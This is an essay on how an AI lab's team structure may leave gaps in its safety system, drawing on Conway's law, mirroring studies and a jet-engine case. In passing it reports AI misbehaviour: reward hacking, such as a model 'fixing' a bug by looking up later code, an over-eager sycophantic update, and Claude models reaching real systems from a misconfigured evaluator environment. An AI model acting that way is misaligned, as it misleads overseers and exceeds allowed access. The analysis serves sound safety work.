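# How the organization of an AI lab shapes where its safety systems fail

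## Conway's law and the parts of an AI safety system

Conway's law is the claim that organizations produce designs that copy their own communication structures. The computer scientist Melvin Conway made the claim in 1968, using compilers and weapon systems as examples, and people today mostly cite it when talking about software. It also suggests one way that a company building large AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, can have capable safety teams and still release a model with a fault that none of them caught. Each team may have done its own part well, while the fault sat where two parts met and the people responsible for them had never discussed it. Sometimes, though, carelessness or weak tests fully explain the fault.

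### Conway's argument

Conway (1968) argues in *How Do Committees Invent?* that before design work starts, somebody has to divide up the job, which requires at least a rough idea of the parts the finished system will have. The division of labour therefore already contains design decisions, whether or not anyone notices making them. Conway writes that no design group is "both organized and unbiased". Each further delegation narrows what somebody looks into, and so narrows the range of designs the organization can still reach.

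If two parts of a system interact in a way that matters to how it runs, the groups that designed them must at some point have agreed on an interface, meaning the terms on which the parts exchange things. Groups whose parts don't interact had nothing to negotiate. A diagram with dots for the parts and lines for their interactions therefore matches one with dots for the groups and lines for their dealings, once the parts built by the same group are merged into one dot. Mathematicians call a structure-preserving relation of this kind a homomorphism.

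This would matter less if everyone could talk to everyone, but *n* people form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is 45 pairs for ten people and 4,950 for a hundred. Managers restrict communication so that people can get work done, often along the lines of command, and the design ends up with interfaces only where the organization allowed people to communicate. Conway gives the example of a contract research organization that had eight people to write two compilers, the programs that translate a programming language for a machine. It assigned five people to COBOL and three to ALGOL, and the resulting compilers ran in five and three phases respectively. In another example, two military services were ordered to develop a common weapon system and, after great effort, produced one whose structure copied their organization chart.

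Those are anecdotes, and the proof around them is loose. Conway later recalled that *Harvard Business Review* rejected the paper because he had not proved his thesis. The trade magazine *Datamation* published it, and Fred Brooks named the idea in *The Mythical Man-Month*. The *Review*'s objection had some merit. Conway concedes in a footnote that the claim may be trivial, depending on what counts as negotiation. Groups can also discuss parts that never interact. More seriously for safety, two parts can affect each other without any agreement between the people who built them.

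Colfer and Baldwin (2016) write in *The Mirroring Hypothesis* that when designers don't communicate, their components can have no effective dependencies, although there may be "latent dependencies that cause the system to break down". These latent dependencies are the important part for an AI lab, because when two teams don't talk, they have no agreed interface, but one team's part still affects the other's.

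### Mirroring and congruence

The mirroring hypothesis, the testable form of Conway's law, is that ties between people correspond to dependencies between the parts they build. Two parts have a technical dependency if changing one may require changing the other. An organizational tie is a link between people or teams that helps them coordinate. Colfer and Baldwin count three main types of tie: communication, a shared location and a shared employer. Researchers often use location or employer as a stand-in for communication because conversations are hard to observe.

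Their illustration has three tasks, and the only dependency is that Task 2 depends on Task 1. The x below marks that dependency. The dots on the diagonal are placeholders.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task 1** | · | | |
| **Task 2** | x | · | |
| **Task 3** | | | · |

In this example, Alice is responsible for Task 1, Bob for Task 2 and Carol for Task 3. A second matrix uses capital letters to show these assignments and "ab" to show a link between Alice and Bob.

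| | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | A | | |
| **Bob** | ab | B | |
| **Carol** | | | C |

The organization mirrors the system when the matrix of dependencies between components and the matrix of communication between the people who build them have their off-diagonal entries in the same cell. Here, Alice and Bob need to talk because their components depend on each other, and they do, while Carol can work independently.

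Congruence puts a number on the match. It is the share of technical dependencies that are matched by communication between the people responsible, or

congruence = matched dependencies ÷ all dependencies.

In real teams, people work on several tasks and share them with others, so the calculation needs an extra step, which *Individualized Socio-Technical Congruence* gives. Let *D* be the matrix of dependencies between tasks and *A* the matrix of who works on which task. Then *A* × *D* × *A*ᵀ, where *A*ᵀ is *A* with its rows and columns swapped, shows which people depend on each other's work. Congruence is the proportion of those required links that also appear in the record of who communicated.

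In the example each person has exactly one task, so the required links are the same as the dependency matrix. There is one dependency and one matching tie, so congruence is 1. Suppose that halfway through the project Task 3 comes to depend on Task 2 as well, and nobody tells Carol. Only one of the two dependencies now has a matching tie, so congruence falls to 0.5. The join between Bob's work and Carol's has become an unmatched interface, a technical dependency between two parts whose teams do not communicate about it. The ties did not change with the work. This is common enough that Cataldo and Herbsleb, in *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures* (2013), built their whole approach around dependencies that shift during a project.

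They also show how much congruence depends on what counts as a tie. They computed it four ways for a data-storage product built by 114 developers in eight teams, counting two developers as tied if they belonged to the same team, worked at the same site, had commented on the same change request, or had discussed it in a chat channel. When only shared team membership counted, the values for individual source files ranged from 0.156 to 0.421. Most of the required links therefore crossed team boundaries, and developers either covered them by other means or left them uncovered. The measure also counts every dependency equally, which is a weakness for safety work because a lab could score 0.99 even if its one gap were in the most dangerous place.

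People don't have enough attention for everyone to talk to everyone, and mirroring lets them ignore most of the system most of the time. *Architectures, Coordination, and Distance* (1999) quotes the software engineer David Parnas, who defined a module as "a responsibility assignment rather than a subprogram". A good assignment lets its holder make decisions without consulting much of the company. But Colfer and Baldwin warn that dividing a system into modules too early misses dependencies that nobody has found yet, and that the whole system may fail as a result.

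The mirroring hypothesis predicts that a system's design will correspond to the structure of the organization that builds it, but not which causes the other. Conway thought that ties between people shape the design. The sociologist James Thompson, who reached a version of the same idea in 1967, apparently without knowing of Conway, argued that the work should shape the organization, with people whose tasks are interdependent sitting together and sharing a boss who can settle disputes. Colfer and Baldwin, who found mirroring common but not universal in their review of 142 studies, allow for both directions. A fault on the boundary between two teams therefore does not show that the boundary caused it, since managers may have put the boundary there because the work was already divided at that point.

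### The parts of a safety system

A lab's safety system is everything it uses to keep a model's behaviour acceptable, including training rewards, evaluations, monitors, filters, system prompts and launch review. The lab applies these parts in a rough order, and different people work on each.

The first part of an AI safety system is the model's training data. A language model begins as a base model that has learned to continue text, and developers then train it further on examples of good answers. At OpenAI, people or existing models write those examples, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published after withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT too eager to please. Some of the relevant knowledge comes from outside the lab. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company's Safeguards team works with ThroughLine,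 an online crisis-support organization, on conversations about self-harm, and passes what it learns to the people who train the model.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. Developers give the model a prompt and let it write responses. They give each response a rating, called the reward, then adjust the model so that highly rated responses become more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. OpenAI combines many reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. In the simplest case the total would be a weighted sum, *R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …, where each *r* is one signal and each *w* its weight. Adding a new signal makes every existing signal a smaller share of the total, even if their weights stay the same. This creates a technical dependency between the signals, whether or not the people responsible for them have met.

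Much of this training now happens inside reinforcement learning environments. Barber and Denain drew on interviews with 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They describe an environment as the actions a model can take plus the surroundings that determine what those actions do. An environment might be a copy of a code repository or a clone of Excel, and each task in it consists of a prompt and a grader. Labs build some environments in house, buy others from specialist startups or from data vendors such as Mercor and Surge, and partner with companies whose products the model will have to operate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions environment owners, environment quality and monitoring teams, an alignment training team and a reinforcement learning team within that one company.

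The grader turns an attempt into a score. It may be an automatic software test, or another language model that checks the answer against a list of criteria. Either can be wrong, and then the model learns to exploit the error, which is called reward hacking. One researcher interviewed by Barber and Denain gave the example of a model that "fixes" a bug by looking up later versions of the code. Their interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for roughly a month and flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Rewards and environments now have to conform to an agreed specification. This is about the closest example of Conway's negotiated interface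 in a lab's public writing, though Anthropic does not describe what its teams had agreed before.

Evaluations test the model without training it. At Anthropic, the Safeguards team checks whether answers comply with the usage policy. The company's page of voluntary commitments lists outside testers such as the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit METR, and also describes research on emerging risks by Anthropic's own teams. Google assigns manual red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, to specialist teams outside the model development team, according to its *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card*. The developers then receive "high-level findings". This separation is useful because people are poor judges of their own work, but it means the developers get a summary when they might otherwise have talked with the testers.

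A lab's launch review determines which safety findings affect the decision to release a model. In May 2025 OpenAI listed capability tests, hands-on sessions with internal experts, safety evaluations and trials with a small number of users as parts of its review. Only some of these were launch-blocking, meaning that a failure stops the release, and those mostly concerned direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also evaluated hallucination and deception, but used the results more to track progress. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance on the model too, but their work was not yet part of the deployment process. A lab can therefore employ people who study a fault and still have no process for using their findings in the launch decision.

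The system prompt is text that a developer places ahead of the user's conversation. Editing it changes the model's behaviour without retraining, so it is the quickest part to change, but results from evaluations under the old text may not hold under the new one. Several teams and at least one automated system can alter the prompt. When Anthropic's tests or detectors flag harmful output, the Safeguards team can work with the fine-tuning teams on new rewards or a changed system prompt. Automatic classifiers, smaller checks that run alongside a conversation, can also trigger extra instructions in the prompt when a user seems to want spam or malware.

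The last part is monitoring the model in use, and what it finds should feed back into the first part. Anthropic's Safeguards team runs the classifiers, looks for patterns across many conversations and investigates serious misuse. In a job listing, Anthropic asks the team's engineers to report patterns of abuse to the research teams, who can then train the model to resist them. If those reports don't reach the research teams, the next model may start with the same weakness.

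### Failure boundaries

A failure boundary is a join between parts of a safety system, or the edge of what the system covers, where faults pass unnoticed. A likely example of a join is the point where separate training changes are combined. OpenAI often tests many small changes independently and then combines them into one model, so the separate tests can't detect a fault that only the combination produces. The final evaluations have to catch that fault, and they may miss it if nobody thought to test for it.

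In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached real computer systems from a misconfigured test environment that belonged to an outside evaluator. Its staff had spent months tightening security and extending the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, but Anthropic wrote in August that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially third-party evaluations. Arguably, the failure also lay at the boundary between two firms with separate staff. Anthropic's remedy fits that reading, since it asked every organization that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to common practices, including a check of the network configuration before each evaluation.

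Documents like these don't contain enough information to compute a lab's congruence. They name teams and describe some hand-offs, but the calculation also requires knowing who was responsible for which reward or test, and who talked to whom about it. OpenAI's statement that a line of research had not reached its deployment process is the lab's own account, but the further claim that two particular teams had failed to talk is usually an outsider's inference.

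## A review of 142 studies on whether products mirror organizations

AI labs publish little about who talks to whom, so the evidence for mirroring has to come from other industries. Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies of it, most from 2000 to 2015, and found that products usually mirror the firms that make them. The main exception is open-source software, which anyone may read and change and which volunteers often write.

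### How they chose and judged the studies

In 2009 Colfer and Baldwin searched 19 journals for articles that mentioned modularity or product architecture alongside phrases such as "division of labor" and "organizational structure". They also searched an index of computing literature to catch newer work on open-source projects. They followed references, added studies they already knew, and excluded studies that lacked the data to compare technical dependencies with organizational ties. That left 103 studies, and a second round in 2015 added 39. Software is the largest group in the final sample, ahead of cars and semiconductors.

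In 68 of the studies, researchers asked whether technical dependencies and organizational ties correlate. Colfer and Baldwin call these studies descriptive and rated each one as showing a high, partial or no correlation. They call the other 74 normative, because researchers compared how well mirrored and unmirrored organizations perform. Performance is a separate question with a more complicated answer, since a company can mirror its product closely and still lose its market.

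They also sorted the studies into three types by the kind of organization examined. In industry studies, researchers asked whether a new product design had changed the structure of an entire industry, as when specialist firms formed to make parts for modular computers. Firm studies covered a single company or its dealings with suppliers and partners. The third type covered open collaborative projects, most of which make software.

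| Type of study | Strong support | Partial support | No support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industries | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Within one firm | 12 | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| Buyers and suppliers | 13 | 1 | 3 | 17 |
| Management of knowledge | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Alliances and consortia | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| **All industry and firm studies** | 35 (70%) | 11 (22%) | 4 (8%) | 50 |
| **Open collaborative projects** | 5 (28%) | 3 (17%) | 10 (56%) | 18 |

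The row for single firms is the closest match to an AI lab. In that row, 12 of 16 studies (75%) found that people communicated where their components depended on each other. The sample is small, and if two of those 12 had found no mirroring, the share would be 63%. The row for buyers and suppliers is also relevant, because labs buy training environments and hire outside testers. Three of the four single-firm studies that found no mirroring were about software, which is a little worrying because software is the closest of these industries to AI.

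### Why open-source projects differ

Ten of the 18 studies of open projects found no mirroring, or 9 of 17 without one that Colfer and Baldwin label a "flawed study". They think digital tools explain the difference. A volunteer who wants to change a program can download it, read the code, make the change and see what happens. If the change breaks something, someone restores the previous version. The volunteer may never need to speak to whoever wrote the neighbouring part, because the code shows what that person did. In the 2010 version of their review, Colfer and Baldwin called this "actionable transparency", meaning that everyone can see the work and act on it.

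Contributors also form groups that work together intensely for a short time and then break up. On FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, developers in different parts of the world changed the same module on the same day. Colfer and Baldwin argue that such bursts don't contradict mirroring, and only show that temporary ties have become easy to form. That is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because if any exchange of messages counts as a tie, almost every project that works will look mirrored.

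Coordinating through the code is best suited to small changes, where each person can choose well without knowing what the others are about to do. Gosme (2025), in *Causal symmetrization as an empirical signature of operational autonomy in complex systems*, objects that Colfer and Baldwin never explain how a coherent design emerges when nobody is in charge. They do partly explain it by noting that many projects have a core of regular contributors who work across the whole system and talk to each other often.

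Firms can use the same tools, and Colfer and Baldwin expected them to. Frequent contact may also make up for a poor match between teams and product, as coordination across teams did in the computer simulations in *Organizing for Software Product Development*. An AI lab whose engineers share a code repository could therefore look more like an open-source project than one would expect from its organization chart.

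### Matched products

MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, compared pairs of products that do the same job, one built by a dispersed open-source community and the other by a firm or a small, close-knit team. Colleagues at one site can easily ask how each other's parts work, so they can cope with a tangled design that volunteers who never meet would struggle with. If mirroring holds, the open-source product should be more modular, meaning that a change to one part has little effect on the rest.

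They measured this with propagation cost, the average share of a system's files that a change to one file could affect. To calculate it, they used an automatic tool that read the source code and listed the function calls between files. A function call is an instruction in one place that asks for a task defined in another. If file A calls a function in file B, A depends on B, so a change to B may affect A.

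Suppose a program has three files, where A calls B and B calls C. In the matrix below, a 1 means that the file in that row depends on the file in that column.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal holds 1s because changing a file always affects that file. A never calls C directly, but it depends on C through B, so that cell holds a 1 as well. If *M* is the matrix of direct calls, then *M*² shows the chains of two calls, *M*³ the chains of three, and so on. Adding them up gives the full matrix,

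*V* = *M*⁰ + *M*¹ + *M*² + …,

in which each pair of files counts once, however many chains connect them. Propagation cost is the share of cells in *V* that are filled. Here it is 6 out of 9, or 67%. Counting by file gives the same answer, since a change to C can reach three files, a change to B two, and a change to A only one, which averages two files out of three.

If A instead calls both B and C, and B calls nothing, the program still has two calls, but only five cells hold a 1 and the propagation cost falls to 56%. Two programs with the same number of calls can therefore differ in how far a change may spread. The measure counts only possible effects, and many changes to C would not break A. Software engineers have since used it to judge how easy code is to maintain. *A Longitudinal Study of Identifying and Paying Down Architectural Debt* (2018), for example, applied it to one company's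 code before and after a clean-up.

MacCormack and colleagues studied five types of product and added a second comparison for operating systems because Solaris was much bigger than Linux. The last column gives ratios calculated from their figures.

| Product | Open community | Firm or small team | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash, 7.7% | MyBooks, 47.1% | 6.1 |
| Word processor | AbiWord, 8.3% | StarWriter, 41.8% | 5.1 |
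| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric, 23.6% | StarCalc, 54.3% | 2.3 |
| Operating system | Linux 2.1.32, 7.2% | Solaris, 22.6% | 3.1 |
| Operating system | Linux 2.6.8, 7.2% | XNU, 24.8% | 3.4 |
| Database | MySQL, 11.3% | Berkeley DB, 43.2% | 3.8 |

The open-source product had the lower propagation cost every time, by a factor of 2.3 to 6.1. The paper's abstract gives the difference as "up to a factor of eight", but you only get close to eight by comparing StarCalc, a spreadsheet, with Linux, an operating system. The differences are still large. On average, a change to one Solaris file could reach more than 2,400 others. The number of direct calls doesn't explain the pattern. Gnumeric has more of them for its size than StarCalc does, yet a change in StarCalc can travel more than twice as far.

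Gnumeric has an unusually high propagation cost among the open-source products, at 23.6%. MacCormack and colleagues found that one person had made almost 40% of the changes to it and four people about 70%. In Apache, an open-source web server with a propagation cost below 1%, the top four had made less than a quarter. Gnumeric therefore had a close-knit team, and its tangled design fits the hypothesis. But the researchers looked for this explanation after seeing the anomaly, and they mention that spreadsheets may just need more interconnected designs. StarCalc, the other spreadsheet, has the highest propagation cost in the table.

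The sample is small because companies guard their source code. For StarWriter and StarCalc, the researchers used the first public version of the code, released after years of development inside a German firm. Berkeley DB had an open-source licence, but it counts as the product of a tight organization because it was written by a handful of people who worked closely together. If the type of organization made no difference, the chance of all five product types differing in the expected direction would be (½)⁵, or about 3%. The differences between individual files are also highly significant within each pair, but they are weaker evidence than that suggests, because files in the same product share developers and a history. Comparing thousands of files can show that two products differ, but not that their organizations are the reason.

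MacCormack and colleagues compared how loosely connected each organization and each product was overall, not whether the people who talked were the people whose files depended on each other. Their results therefore do not necessarily contradict the review, where open-source projects were the main exception to mirroring. Liu (2015), in *Products and Organizations, Mirrors in a Funhouse*, points out that two networks can be equally modular and still have little structural correspondence, so comparing their modularity could falsely support the hypothesis. The review has the same weakness. Colfer and Baldwin counted five studies of open projects as strong support, four of them because the code was modular and easy to understand. Only one found that technical dependencies went together with communication, which is the evidence that matters for finding unmatched interfaces.

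### Which causes which

MacCormack and colleagues give two explanations for their results and think both probably apply. Designs may gradually come to resemble the organization because people who sit together take shortcuts through each other's code. Or designers may choose the structure on purpose, because an open project needs a modular design to attract contributors, while a firm may care more about speed. Managers can also override the tendency of designs to mirror organizations. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* tracks a deliberate redesign of the Mozilla web browser, and its results indicate that such decisions can greatly change a program's structure.

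Selection could produce the same table even if organizations had no effect on design. Volunteers choose which projects to join, and they may avoid tangled ones. MacCormack and colleagues only included successful open-source projects with at least 300 source files, so a tangled project that nobody joined could not have entered the sample. This may have been happening to Gnumeric, which had more than 50 contributors at its peak and later only 10 to 15. MacCormack and colleagues suggest that its design may have driven people away.

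Timing is also a problem, because open-source projects often start after others have worked out how to build that kind of product. The sampled version of MyBooks dates from the early 1990s, while GnuCash began in 1997. The comparison of Linux and Solaris best answers this objection, because both drew on the older Unix system and their developers worked at about the same time.

Gosme tried to test causation directly, using 11,042 project-months of data from 50 large open-source projects. The method was Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one series helps to predict another. In young projects, developers' activity was a better predictor of how much of the code's structure survived than structure was of activity. In mature projects, the influence was nearly equal in both directions, with a ratio of 0.94, where 1 would be perfect balance. This is weak evidence for two-way causation,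 because Gosme measured activity rather than who communicated with whom, and because the result weakens or even reverses if the line between young and mature falls at 25% or 40% of a project's life instead of 20%, 33% or 50%.

A correlation between team structure and product structure is enough reason for an AI lab to check for gaps where teams don't talk to each other. It is much weaker evidence that reorganizing the teams would change the system, because it doesn't show which one shapes the other.

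### How far to trust the counts

Colfer and Baldwin counted every study equally, whether it covered a single project or hundreds of components. They acknowledge that their ratings were subjective. They separated the descriptive studies from the normative ones only in 2015, at the suggestion of reviewers, after analysing most of the sample. A count of published studies can't correct for unpublished ones, and findings of no link between teams and products are probably harder to publish, so the 70% figure is more likely to be too high than too low.

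Liu separately reviewed 104 articles and found support in 79% of those about single firms, 79% of those about relations between firms, and 72% of those about industries. This is limited confirmation, because Liu included purely theoretical articles and counted support that was indirect or held only under certain conditions. Liu also adjusted the search terms until the search returned 16 well-known articles from Colfer and Baldwin's references, so the two samples are bound to overlap. The reviews disagree about industries, where Colfer and Baldwin found their strongest support, in seven of seven studies, and Liu found the weakest, with seven of 32 articles contradicting the hypothesis.

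Later findings have been more mixed. *Coordinating Interdependencies in an Open Source Software Project* repeated an earlier analysis of how an open-source project coordinates its work. It found moderately strong support for the original findings, but the results varied across three other projects. *In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence* (2021) raises the possibility that Conway's law has no observable consequences.

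### From code to trained models

Colfer and Baldwin's sample ends in mid-2015, and their list of industries includes nothing like a large AI model. This matters because a tool can list the function calls in ordinary software, where programmers write each one. Reward signals also depend on each other, since they all shape the same model, but nobody writes those dependencies down. In the worst case, every training signal can affect every behaviour, so every cell of the matrix holds a 1 and the propagation cost is 100%, however the lab is organized.

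So a trained model may not mirror its lab the way software mirrors a firm, and it may have many of the latent dependencies that Colfer and Baldwin warn about. Mirroring also seems to require stability, and few things about a frontier model stay stable for long. *Beyond the “Mirroring” Hypothesis* covers 100 components at three air-conditioning firms and found that companies shared less information with the suppliers of loosely coupled parts, as mirroring predicts, but only when the component's design was stable.

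The open-source exception probably doesn't apply to AI labs, because it depends on people being able to read the shared product and see what a change did. Engineers can read the code for a colleague's reward, but they can't read the trained weights in the same way to see how that reward affected the model's behaviour. They mostly have to train the model and test it. Filters, monitors and evaluation software are more like the products in these studies, because people design them piece by piece and can inspect how the pieces connect.

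## A jet engine project and the interfaces its teams did not discuss

*The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development* (Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles, 2004) examined the components of a jet engine, whereas MacCormack and colleagues compared whole products. For each pair of components, it checked whether the teams that designed them had communicated. For 220 of the 569 documented interfaces, the two teams had not communicated directly. Two missed interfaces caused major setbacks, one of which was discovered only after the engine had entered service.

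### How they recorded the two networks

Pratt & Whitney developed the PW4098, an engine for the Boeing 777, from an earlier model. The detailed design phase took ten months, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *When Internal Networking Undermines Innovation*. The engine had 54 components in eight systems, such as the fan and the low-pressure turbine. Each component had its own design team, and the company grouped the teams by system. Every pair of components therefore corresponded to exactly one pair of teams, which makes the comparison much simpler than in most companies.

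To record the interfaces, Sosa and colleagues interviewed engineers who knew the engine's architecture well. Component A has an interface with component B if A depends on B to work properly. The reverse may not be true, so 54 components give 54 × 53 = 2,862 possible interfaces. The engineers considered five types of dependency (spatial, structural, material, energy and information) and rated each from −2 to +2 for its effect on the component. For example, vibration can pass from the vanes of the low-pressure turbine to its blades, and the designers need to prevent that. The strength of an interface is the sum of the five ratings, ignoring minus signs:

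strength = |*c*₁| + |*c*₂| + |*c*₃| + |*c*₄| + |*c*₅|.

Sosa and colleagues called an interface weak if it scored from 1 to 4 and strong if it scored 5 or more. An interface with two dependencies, rated +2 and −1, scores 3 and is weak. A third dependency rated −2 would raise the score to 5 and make the interface strong.

The researchers measured communication by surveying key members of the teams about how often they had asked each of the other teams for technical information at the busiest time, and how critical the exchange was. They combined the answers into a six-point scale and counted anything above zero as an interaction. Three teams' answers were missing, so the researchers assumed that each of those teams had requested information from any team that reported requesting information from it. The results were consistent when they left those three teams out.

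The survey covered whether two teams exchanged technical information, but not whether they discussed every dependency between their components. Two teams that discussed heat but not vibration would still count as matched.

| | Teams interacted | Teams did not interact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Interface** | 349 | 220 | 569 |
| **No interface** | 74 | 2,219 | 2,293 |
| **Total** | 423 | 2,439 | 2,862 |

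Sosa and colleagues found the expected result in 90% of the cells, meaning that teams interacted where there was an interface and didn't where there was none. This figure overstates how well the teams covered the interfaces, because most of those cells are pairs with no interface and no interaction. Congruence, which excludes those pairs, was 61% (349 of 569 documented interfaces). The other 39% had no matching team interaction.

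### Boundaries between groups

Sosa and colleagues expected more mismatches between groups than within them, and the raw counts are consistent with this. Teams discussed 81% of the 231 interfaces within groups, but only 48% of the 338 interfaces between groups. About 176 of the 220 interfaces that teams did not discuss, or four in five, were between groups.

Each team appears in many pairs, so a talkative team affects every pair it belongs to, and a simple significance test isn't appropriate. Sosa and colleagues instead used a statistical model that predicts each link from the links around it, including the tendency of both interfaces and conversations to cluster within groups. With clustering accounted for, the association between interfaces and conversations was stronger between groups than within them, the opposite of what they had predicted.

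The two results are compatible. Within groups, teams made 63% of possible contacts, so even an interface placed at random would have had a 63% chance of being discussed. Between groups, they made only about 8% of possible contacts but discussed 48% of the interfaces. (The 63% and 8% are calculated from the published counts and group sizes.) Engineers who contacted another group usually had a good technical reason. But how the teams compared with chance makes no difference to the engine, and interfaces between groups were still much more likely to go undiscussed than those within groups.

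The teams were grouped by engine system, so every boundary between groups was also a boundary between systems. The data therefore can't show whether teams failed to talk because they belonged to different groups or because engineers thought of the systems as separate. Putting two teams in the same group might remove the first cause but not the second.

Six of the eight systems were modular, meaning that most of their interfaces with other systems were with a few physical neighbours. The other two, the mechanical components and the external parts and controls, had interfaces throughout the engine. In their online supplement, Sosa and colleagues report that teams discussed 36% of the 110 interfaces between different modular systems, compared with 54% of the 228 interfaces between systems that involved either of the other two. Some engineers said they handled interfaces with the widely connected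 systems better because those interfaces tended to affect several aspects of their own design. Dividing a product cleanly may therefore make people less likely to check the few interfaces that remain. The percentages are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the difference is no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.131) when the model also includes indirect connections through a third component.

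### Strong and weak interfaces

Teams discussed 72% of strong interfaces and 53% of weak ones, and the difference held up in the network model. For interfaces between groups, however, Sosa and colleagues found no significant difference between strong and weak ones. They had expected one because talking across a boundary takes effort, and people should save that effort for what matters most.

| Share of interfaces with a matching interaction | Strong | Weak |
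|---|---|---|
| **Within a group** | 87% of 135 | 72% of 96 |
| **Between groups** | 54% of 115 | 45% of 223 |
| **All interfaces** | 72% of 250 | 53% of 319 |

The top row is calculated from the other two. The sample is so small that the gap of nine percentage points between groups could reflect anything from no real difference to one of about 20 points. Teams in different groups still left 46% of their strong interfaces undiscussed, or about 53, compared with about 17 for teams in the same group.

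In follow-up interviews, engineers confirmed that they had thought many of the strong interfaces between groups were weak, so they had not planned for them. The same can happen in any organization, including an AI lab, that relies on its staff to notice which problems are important enough to raise with another team. Sosa and colleagues conclude that managers have to identify the critical interfaces between groups themselves.

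### Contact through a third team

An unmatched interface isn't always a gap, because a team may get the information it needs from somebody else. If team C talks to both A and B, it can tell A what B has changed. Sosa and colleagues therefore predicted that unmatched interfaces would be more common where two teams had such a go-between.

In 2,439 cases, one team had not asked another for information. Of the cases with no possible go-between, 5% were unmatched interfaces, compared with 10% of those with one and 20% of those with more than one. Some of this pattern probably arises because busy parts of the engine have more interfaces and more conversations of every kind. After the network model adjusted for this, possible go-betweens had no overall effect, but they still had one within groups.

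The interviews suggest that because the PW4098 was based on an earlier engine, many parts were supposed to keep their positions, so teams had little reason to discuss the interfaces between them. But the loads and temperatures at some of those interfaces changed. Teams in the same group heard about the changes through shared colleagues, while teams in different groups often had none. Informal contact can also do harm. *Can Informal Communication Networks Disrupt Coordination?* (Sosa, Gargiulo and Rowles, 2015) investigates whether shared contacts may themselves produce mismatches between communication and dependencies.

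Pratt & Whitney also had six integration teams, which designed no components and were responsible for making the whole engine work. Sosa and colleagues found no significant evidence that these teams carried information between groups, though one would expect them to. This is not strong evidence that the teams were useless, because they talked to almost everybody, which left few pairs of teams without access to them for comparison. Sosa and colleagues left them out of the main analysis for a similar reason.

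### What the missed interfaces cost

Two of the programme's major setbacks happened because teams from different modular systems had missed a strong interface between their components. In the first, excessive loads damaged hardware in early development tests. Engineers had to use special procedures to take the engine apart, redesign the affected components and rebuild the test engines. In the second, excessive loads shortened the life of a critical component, and nobody found out until the first engines had entered service. The second problem cost substantially more to fix because it affected engines in production as well as those in development.

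Sosa and colleagues don't give costs in dollars. They describe only two cases, although there were 70 strong unmatched interfaces, so most evidently did not cause a disaster. Some were probably unchanged from the earlier engine, and go-betweens may have covered others. The weak unmatched interfaces typically reduced performance or durability very slightly, but an engine may stay in use for 25 to 30 years, long enough for small losses to add up to significant warranty and service costs.

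The company had tried to prevent this. Its teams regularly updated a Component Requirements Document, partly to give them a reason to talk to teams in other groups. In two cases, teams followed the written requirements and saw no need to meet. According to Sosa and colleagues, the teams would have discovered further ways for loads to pass between their components if they had met. The document didn't mention these, and they caused problems later.

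### Conversations that nobody expected

In 74 cases, a team had asked another for technical information although the experts had listed no interface between their components. Twenty-five of these cases were between teams working on different modular systems, and many of those 25 corresponded to real interfaces that the experts had missed.

Engineers don't know all the interfaces of a complicated machine when design begins, and they discover some of them during the work. Some teams at Pratt & Whitney remembered trouble with earlier engines and consulted other teams before testing started. A low-pressure turbine team, for instance, realized that a test planned for the fan would send high loads through the entire engine, and that it needed to meet a fan team to estimate the effect. The fan can affect the turbine without touching it, because loads can travel through the parts between them. An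 unexpected conversation can therefore point to a direct interface missing from the list, or to an indirect one that the list was never meant to include.

The most dangerous case is an interface that the experts didn't list and the teams didn't discuss. It would be among the 2,219 pairs with neither an interface nor an interaction, where it looks the same as a pair of unrelated components. So the 61% is the share of documented interfaces that had a matching conversation, and the share of all interfaces could be higher or lower.

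For the next engine, managers created dedicated teams, or gave existing teams more responsibility, to handle the critical interfaces the study uncovered. One new team dealt with the burner's effects on downstream components, and another with the loads that spread through the engine when a fan blade breaks off. Sosa and colleagues don't report whether these teams prevented any problems.

All of this comes from one engine at one company, and from people's memories of their own conversations. The list of interfaces also depends on the experts' judgement. Sosa and colleagues claim only an association. They think interfaces mostly cause conversations, but allow that conversations may sometimes determine the interfaces, as Conway believed.

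### Warranty repairs at a car maker

Two expensive mistakes are too few to show that mismatches generally make products worse. Testing that requires comparing how often many different parts of a product fail. Gokpinar, Hopp and Iravani (2010) did this at a major car company in *The Impact of Misalignment of Organizational Structure and Product Architecture on Quality*, using warranty repairs to measure quality.

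The researchers couldn't rely on a survey because they needed cars that had been on sale for at least a year, whose design had begun as much as five years earlier, and many of the engineers had since changed jobs. Hopp proposed using email and phone records, but the company considered that too intrusive, according to the trade website Reliable Plant. The researchers instead used engineering change orders, the forms on which engineers record new parts and changes to existing ones. *In-house Globalization* (Gokpinar, Hopp and Iravani, 2011) describes the contents of these forms, including who initiated the change, why, and which other parts and engineers it affects. From these records, the researchers could reconstruct how the car's subsystems depended on each other and which engineers had dealt with each other.

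The coordination deficit measures how far a subsystem's connections in the product exceed the connections between the engineers responsible. If the design of a front seat depends heavily on the door trim, but the change orders show little contact between the two sets of engineers, the seat has a large deficit. Unlike congruence, the deficit takes into account how closely two subsystems depend on each other as well as whether they do.

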